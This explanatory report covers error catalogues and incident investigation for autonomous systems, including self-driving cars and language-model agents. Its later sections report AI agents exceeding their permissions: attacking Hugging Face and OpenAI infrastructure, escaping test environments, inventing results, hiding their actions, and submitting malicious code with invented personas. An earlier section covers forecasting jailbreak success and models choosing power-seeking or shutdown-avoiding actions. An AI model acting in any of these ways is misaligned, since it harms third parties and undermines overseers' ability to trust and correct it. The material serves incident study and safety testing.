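| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

To test the method, they used a Claude model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which didn't require generating thousands of answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, for two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training.

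The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% in the more favourable case of forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but a developer can still use such a forecast to see that a failure absent from the sample is likely to appear in use. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of studying the worst ones.

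In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any of the prompts would succeed more than half the time.

They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would, for instance, increase its power or help it avoid being shut down. When they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, the average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method's corresponding errors were 12 and 18 points.

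The forecasts were less useful for planning an audit. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether an auditor with a fixed budget should buy many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. They picked the better option in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a hundredfold.

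These experiments assume that the public's prompts resemble the sample, which may not hold when an attacker studies the model and changes tactics. They also cover collections at most 1,000 times as large as the sample. Researchers must define the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can forecast how often a listed error will occur but can't find new kinds of error.

### What a search program can't find

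A search program can only find errors that affect its score. In the ACAS X tests, a run with a needless alert would have counted as safe, even if the alert taught pilots to ignore the next one. In some of their tests, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a chosen keyword. That rule would have missed dangerous instructions that didn't use the keyword, and it would have counted a refusal that mentioned the keyword as harmful.

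A program can't find an error in a scene that its simulator can't produce. Lee and colleagues simulated ACAS X with perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed it, so they could not have found a near-collision caused by a faulty reading or by a pilot who followed an air traffic controller instead. The simulator also lacked the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive, which made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

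Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic can test how the software copes with careless drivers, but hazards such as a loose tyre or an icy road would have to be added from another source. This limitation matters more for an error catalogue. To make the simulated drivers crash realistically, the team used a catalogue that divides human error into recognition, decision, performance and sleep errors. A simulated driver errs by briefly overlooking one of the six nearest road users, and the team adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crash rate matched Michigan's.

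The program also has no model of the software under test, so it decides which moments are dangerous by estimating whether a human driver would crash. If a tree's shadow causes an error in the software but wouldn't confuse a person, that estimate won't lead the program to create more shadows. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A program that focuses on situations dangerous to people may therefore run too few tests of situations where machines make mistakes that people wouldn't.

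Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, built test scenarios from a Chinese database of crashes and searched them in simulation for situations that were dangerous for Baidu's driving software. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did. But these scenarios were all variations on crashes already in the database, so the result doesn't show what share of the software's future errors the search would find.

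Jones and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a powerful search may find a prompt so peculiar that nobody would type it, while missing a common failure because it was changing the wrong part of the input. Lee and colleagues reduce the first risk by including probability in the score, but this depends on knowing how likely each event is.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system has no errors of a certain kind by using formal verification, which checks every possibility in a mathematical model. Lee and colleagues say this becomes impractical for large systems, so engineers simplify the model or test only part of it. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says that stress testing and estimates of failure probability give no guarantees, because they don't examine every possible scenario.

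### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can still estimate how much is missing. One method is the Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a log contains *N* failures, and *N*<sub>1</sub> of them are the only one of their kind, then:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *N*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *N*

Suppose a company has logged 500 failures by its agent, and 25 of them are each the only one of their kind. Compared with the other 499 failures in the log, each of those 25 is new. They make up 5% of the log, so the next failure has about a 5% chance of being a new kind, and the catalogue's estimated coverage is 95%.

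The 5% is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the agent fails in one task out of 100, it will fail in a new way about once in 2,000 tasks. The rule also doesn't weight failures by severity, so the missing 5% could include the worst ones.

The result depends on how finely the company sorts its failures. Nearly every failure will count as new if the company treats each wrong refund as a different kind, but almost none will if it groups them all under "wrong payment". The company should settle on its categories before counting failures.

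The log must also be a fair sample of failures in normal use. A search program picks failures that score highly, so 500 failures from a search don't support the same calculation. Search is good at adding entries to a catalogue, but engineers need data from ordinary operation, or from a properly weighted simulation, to measure how complete it is.

A different rule applies when a failure has not happened at all. Setting the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

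95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Applied to driving, the rule shows how far a car would have to go without a crash to demonstrate that it is at least as safe as a human driver:

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 3 per million miles | 1 million |
| Fatal crash | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |

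The rate for all crashes is Liu and colleagues' figure for Michigan, and it is probably too low because many minor crashes go unrecorded. The rate for fatal crashes comes from *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*, a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article by Henry Liu and Yiheng Feng. They calculated that 500 cars might need ten years to drive 100 million miles, and that the developer would have to start again with each new design.

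Feng and colleagues cite *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock, for the conclusion that a road test could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The larger distances apply when a developer wants to show a modest improvement over human drivers, because that requires precise estimates of both accident rates.

In 2019, Waymo's cars had covered only about 10 million miles, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. By early 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in ten American cities, so distances that were once unrealistic are becoming feasible for the biggest fleets. Even so, 200 million driverless miles without a fatal crash would only rule out a rate above about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human average. One fatal crash would raise that limit to 2.4 per 100 million, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

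### Koopman's heavy tail

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, showed why finding and fixing the remaining rare errors one by one might not work.

He imagined two cars, each of which meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all.

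The second car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. If the engineers fix every one, they remove only 1% of the kinds, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The second car's surprises have what statisticians call a heavy tail, because very rare kinds together account for a large share of the total. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach safety by simply driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. He presented the heavy tail as a possibility, with a question mark after it in the slides. Both cars are hypothetical, and a real one would have some common kinds of surprise and some extremely rare ones.

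In *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, argues that software learns rare scenes less efficiently, partly because a driver often has several correct responses. The argument rests on a simplified mathematical model. If it is right, even a surprise that engineers have seen once may be hard to fix with more data.

Engineers can look for surprises in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road. Liu and Feng proposed building a large library of dangerous scenes from crash reports and recordings of ordinary driving, combining their features to create new scenes, and running them repeatedly. To have a 95% chance of meeting a surprise that occurs once in 100 billion miles, a car would have to drive 300 billion miles. Feng and colleagues' method was about 2,100 times as fast as ordinary simulation at estimating crashes caused by other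 vehicles. The same speedup would reduce the 300 billion miles to some 140 million simulated miles, but it isn't guaranteed for a surprise of unknown type, and no number of miles will reveal a surprise that the simulator can't produce.

A better reply to Koopman's example is that it treats every surprise as a separate fault. Uber's software ignored an object's past positions whenever its label changed. The same fault could have caused trouble with a woman pushing a bicycle, a man in a wheelchair or a child carrying a kite, and one repair would have helped with all three. If 100,000 surprises come from 200 faults, engineers may be able to reduce the number of surprises quickly.

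The car may not need to recognise every surprise either, if it can slow down and ask for help. Koopman has moved in this direction. His later, undated article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance, in which a person helps the car from a distance, the "unlikely hero", though he thinks the industry needs to take its effectiveness more seriously. Remote assistance won't help when the software is confidently wrong, because nothing then prompts the car to ask.

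The disagreement is partly about numbers that a large developer could collect. The Good–Turing rule separates Koopman's two cars long before they have driven a billion miles. The table gives the results to expect if engineers record each surprise but fix nothing:

| Miles driven | Surprises | First car: kinds seen | First car: chance the next is new | Second car: kinds seen | Second car: chance the next is new |
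|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 63 | 37% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 500 million | 500 | 99 | 0.7% | 499 | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | under 0.01% | 995 | 99% |

In practice, engineers fix surprises, which removes the repeats that the rule relies on. They can track the interval between surprises instead. If every fix works immediately, the first car will go about 2.7 million miles between surprises after 100 million miles of testing, while the second will still have one about every million miles.

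A developer could test the reply that many surprises share a cause by grouping them by the repair that fixed them, then counting how many surprises each repair prevents in replays of other cases. It could test whether search helps by checking, for every new failure on the road, whether its simulations had already produced one of that kind. Finding a match for 90 of 100 road failures would be much better evidence of coverage than the number of failures the search had found.

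### Unseen kinds of human error

Catalogues of human error are incomplete too. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the four types of driver error account for 92% of the total, so even that broad classification leaves out about 8%. New machines also create new human errors. A study of drivers done before self-driving cars existed could not have recorded someone watching a television show when they were supposed to be supervising the car.

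Small trials reveal as little about people as they do about software. If none of the fourteen crews at Halden had made a certain error, the true rate of that error could still have been as high as 19%. Investigators can't make up for the small sample by running the same crew through 10,000 simulated emergencies.

Catalogues of human errors draw on a far larger sample than catalogues of machine errors. Millions of people have been driving for generations, so any common kind of fatal driving error has probably occurred many times, and police records of fatal crashes are nearly complete. It is less clear how many rare kinds remain unseen. NASA could apply the Good–Turing rule to the categories in its two million aviation reports, but the reports are voluntary, so they are not a fair sample of pilots' errors.

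## Does a catalogue stay valid when the system changes?

Human error changes slowly, so an old crash report still describes mistakes that drivers make today. Self-driving software can change several times a year, so engineers use regression tests to check which catalogued errors still occur.

### Running old failures on new software

Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late for a cyclist at dusk. Engineers save the recording along with a rule for judging the result, for example that the car must stay at least five feet from her. Every new version of the software then has to pass this test before release. If somebody rewrites the braking code next year and brings the error back, the engineers find out before the new code is installed in any car. The company can also correct every copy of the software, on thousands of cars, within days or weeks, whereas when one nurse learns to check a label,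 her colleagues still have to learn it separately.

New errors spread just as fast, and the old cases may not detect them. A library built only from past failures doesn't cover situations that the old version always handled well. To catch new errors in those situations, engineers also have to save successes. Successes far outnumber failures, so someone must choose which are worth rerunning.

Passing an old case can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a language model made an error in 10% of reruns of a case, ten clean reruns of the new model prove little, because the old model would have done the same 35% of the time. Developers who train the new model on the saved cases may fix those cases but not the wider error. Recordings also go out of date. If a company installs different cameras, the old images no longer match what the software will receive. The kidney network in Toronto failed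 just because the file format changed.

A new model can be more accurate overall than its predecessor and still make errors that the old one didn't. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. The model o1 answered 47% of them correctly and hallucinated, or invented an answer, on 16%. Its successor o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. So o3 must have invented answers to some questions that o1 had answered correctly or declined to answer. A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have recorded an improvement, and would need to compare the two models question by question to find the new errors.

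### Three repairs to Waymo's cars

Waymo's recalls are a public record of how such corrections work in practice. When the company decides that a safety defect requires a recall, it files a report with NHTSA. It owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it had finished installing each of these four repairs before it filed the report:

| Error | Cars affected | First known event | Repair on every car | Interval |
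|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pickup truck under tow at an angle | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 days |
| Hits a utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 days |
| Hits gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | About two years |
| Drives past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 days |

In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at such an angle that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could incorrectly predict the movement of a vehicle towed in this position. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers might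 have judged the pickup's movement differently from each other.

Waymo began installing new software nine days later. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024), the company said it did this after "rigorously testing, and validating a fix". Waymo mentions no further collision of this kind in its next three recall reports. That is weak evidence that the repair worked, because those reports concern other defects and Waymo considers such a towing arrangement exceptionally rare.

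The utility pole stood in a Phoenix alley, and an empty Waymo car hit it while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold:

- The pole was within the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The software had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of the harm from hitting it.
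- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

This is close to an ideal catalogue entry, because an engineer can change each condition in a replay. Waymo changed two of them, by improving the software's response to poles and adding the missing edges to the map. It also extended the entry from one wooden pole to "pole-like permanent objects". But in his blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman asked how the low damage score had got through peer review, simulation and road testing. He guessed that the car would have handled the alley in normal driving, and that pulling over there exposed the error. If so, a test library of ordinary drives down alleys would not have caught the error.

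Collisions with gates and chains took much longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem itself and was working on updates. It told the regulator about nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024, when the final update had reached only part of the fleet. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so the entry covers at least two errors. It claims only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision, and gives no rate.

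Waymo does not say in these reports whether its engineers reproduced any of the collisions. In all three, the entry for the cause of the defect is "NR", for "not reported". An outsider can learn what Waymo changed, but not which tests the new software passed.

### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software was supposed to do the same, and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

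On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that used a different method to predict what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car with this version would sometimes stop for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The rule about blocking was older, but Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the new release. The old rule and the new method could each have passed their own tests. Replaying a recording of an earlier car waiting correctly behind a school bus might have exposed the error, since even open-loop replay can detect a command to move off too soon. Waymo does not say whether it ran such a test.

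Waymo'sn first known case came to light through the company's monitoring on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. NHTSA began an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that there had probably been other cases. In October, Waymo's engineers also noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and traced the increase to the August release. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation".

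The violations continued. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that cameras on its buses had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have received the repair yet, but that can't explain violations after 17 November. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

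The simplest explanation is that "drives past a stopped school bus" covers several errors and Waymo had repaired one of them. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some of the cars had not stopped, which is a different error from stopping and then moving off. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before August.

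In early December, Waymo took two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven school buses of different makes. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) quote Waymo describing its work with the district as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the signals. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the test.

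Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) have since described one violation in detail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

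Most of this could pass a regression test of the software alone, because the car stopped and requested help. A person gave the wrong answer, so another software update might not prevent the same error. An error catalogue for Waymo's cars therefore has to cover the company's remote staff and what they can see on their screens. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released these findings in March. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reported that the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months.

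In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the repair had worked. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents reported in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (quoted in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is some evidence of progress, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

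Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers commit far more violations in total. Before Austin installed cameras on its buses, the district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year. That figure has since fallen to a little over 7,000, partly because fewer drivers reoffend. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which these totals do not include. The decline shows that human drivers can be corrected too, though slowly and one at a time.

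Errors in construction zones followed a similar course in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. Later, three of its cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November because the incidents had recurred after "corrective actions".

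Waymo's quick repairs support the optimists. But the errors that came back were broad, involving many kinds of bus signal or road closure, while the two with no known recurrence were narrow. An entry such as "drives past a stopped school bus" can stay in the catalogue through many versions of the software, but engineers should not mark it as repaired until they know how many separate errors it covers.

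### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A catalogue entry would stay useful longer if it applied to other systems. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

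Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. So engineers who find an error in one leading model have good reason to test its rivals and its successor for it.

The 60% figure may overstate how much the models' errors have in common. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one, and Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half the tasks of one benchmark. Two models can also choose the same wrong answer for different reasons, and they would then need different repairs. Agents can differ in more ways than models answering multiple-choice questions, as the airline benchmark showed.

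Shared errors also make it harder to build the catalogue. Researchers often use one model to grade another, and a grader that would have chosen the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct.

### When the old model is gone

Many language models run only on their developer's servers, so outsiders can't reproduce a model's errors once the developer withdraws it. The catalogue still contains the prompt, the wrong answer and perhaps how often the error occurred, but outsiders can't check that frequency or test a new explanation.

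This has already affected published research. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that researchers would be unable to reproduce the many papers that relied on it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access.

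Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep all of them running for the public, citing the cost and complexity of serving many models.

Weights alone may not reproduce an error, because some faults, like Anthropic's in 2025, depend on the type of chip. If an investigator ran the same weights on other hardware ten years later, the model might answer correctly, and the catalogue entry would look like a mistake.

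Open models are safer in this respect, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights of Qwen3-235B and the right software can repeat Horace He's experiment with the question about Richard Feynman. Once a closed model is withdrawn, an outsider can only give the old prompt to its successor. The catalogue entry is still useful if the successor makes the same error. If it doesn't, the outsider can't tell whether the developer fixed the error or the error was always rarer than the catalogue suggested.

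## Who can see the logs and run the replays?

Outsiders rarely see a closed model's logs, and they usually can't rerun the model under the developer's conditions, even while it is still in service. A company with a thorough private catalogue of errors can repair its own product, but other people need the entries too. A regulator has to check that a repair worked, as NHTSA is trying to do with Waymo and school buses. An injured person has to prove what went wrong. A rival may have the same error in its own system without knowing it, much as TWA never heard about the United crew's narrow escape in 1974.

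Outsiders may also recognise errors that a company has overlooked, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health program.

### Cruise and the video of a crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall report the following month, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

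By the next morning, Cruise's staff had video that showed the dragging, and they met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA that day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had planned to play the video and let officials draw their own conclusions. The staff didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

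Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find proof that staff had set out to deceive anyone. But Cruise had also sent NHTSA a written crash report that left out the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

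Cruise's recording showed what the car had done, but officials got an incomplete account because they depended on what Cruise's staff chose to play, say and write. If the officials had all received a copy of the video on the first day, the bad connections would not have mattered.

### The crash data on Tesla's servers

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disagreed about whether Tesla had the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

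Shortly after the impact, the car sent crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. With a hacker's help, the plaintiffs' experts recovered information from the car's Autopilot computer showing that the car had uploaded the data. Tesla then found it on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not tried to hide evidence.

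Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. On 1 August 2025 a jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and awarded about $243 million in damages against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't show how much the recovered data mattered, since the jury also heard how Tesla had promoted Autopilot and where the company let drivers use it.

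The plaintiffs got the data because the car still contained evidence of the upload and they could afford experts to find it. A customer whose AI agent made a wrong payment would probably have no computer like the car's to examine, because the agent runs on the company's servers.

### What companies have to record and report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver-assistance systems since 2021. Cruise filed its false report under this requirement. The agency relaxed the requirement from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, and they don't have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed.

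A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An error catalogue needs all three. Without the written account, outsiders can see the date, place and injuries but can't tell what kind of error was involved, and without the version they can't tell whether a later release fixed it. In the data NHTSA published in 2025, Waymo's accounts were readable, while Tesla had claimed confidentiality for the accounts of its robotaxi crashes.

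UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Each car must have a data storage system that records the time whenever the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. National law determines who can read these records. The United States does not apply the regulation.

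Such a recorder can show whether a person or the software was driving, but it doesn't have to store images, object labels or predicted paths. In Tempe, it would have shown that Uber's software was in control, but not that the software kept discarding the woman's past positions.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that make or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and require the makers to give authorities access on request. The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk hiring and credit scoring systems until December 2027.

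For most systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for and leaves the details to the developer. A log might therefore comply without recording the random settings or the state of outside tools, both of which an investigator would need for an exact replay. The public also gets no right to read the logs.

In October 2026, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify the people and organisations affected by their models' unauthorised actions and to deal with the incidents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, an article in Russian that cites Bloomberg. A notice gives victims some information, but much less than a transcript would.

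### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation, so they had to negotiate their access. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in total on its premises. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credits they used for their analysis.

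OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request. The questions covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment. The investigators could therefore describe the error in detail, but they were not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the later activity was also out of scope.

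OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

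This statement is valuable because it comes from people who saw what OpenAI removed. But it applies only to the questions they were allowed to investigate, and they could not vouch for data they never received. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request datasets from the company. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

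The investigators also could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't restart them from a recorded point or rerun them with one condition changed. For example, they couldn't test whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if told that the scorer would not read their transcripts.

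OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents, which anyone repeating the test would need. Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its own systems. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may leave a second log there, outside its developer's control.

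### METR's 44 incidents and its proposal

METR had already started to collect such incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others invented results or hid what they had done.

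METR's *Progress Report* (2026) plots the incidents on a chart. One axis shows how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and the other shows how much it did to avoid detection. An agent that uses a forbidden internet connection and says so would therefore be in a different part of the chart from one that uses it and deletes the evidence.

METR took the 44 incidents from published documents, companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests. The total therefore depends partly on what the companies noticed and were willing to share, and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. NASA's aviation reports have the same weakness. But METR had access to cases that would not appear in a catalogue built from public reports, such as the one that MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes. That project uses language models to classify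 reports from the AI Incident Database. Its developers are checking the classifications against those of experts, but even perfect classification would not add evidence missing from the reports.

Preparing records for outsiders can also improve a company's own catalogue. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

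After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead the investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder lists the access they would need:

- The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations.
- Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident.
- Interviews with staff.
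- The ability to search the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how this changes the model's behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators received over a thousand transcripts, used mostly AI agents to analyse them, and interviewed nine researchers. But they could not run the main model and had agreed not to investigate its training.

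A later incident shows how much investigators can learn by rerunning a model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while the rates for three other models tested under similar conditions ranged from 0% to 13%.

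The difference is good evidence that the attack depended on something particular to Mythos 5 and not only on the situation. It doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would get into that situation. AISI published an analysis, which found that the model often continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI had been running the test, so it didn't depend on Anthropic to disclose the incident.

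### Reasons for keeping logs private

Publishing every transcript would harm people who had nothing to do with the error. The logs may contain a chatbot user's medical problems or the accounts of an office agent's client. Victims may want privacy too. The Insider reports that one Claude model sent police a false tip about a murder through a web form, and that other Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic left some of the government bodies involved unnamed at their request.

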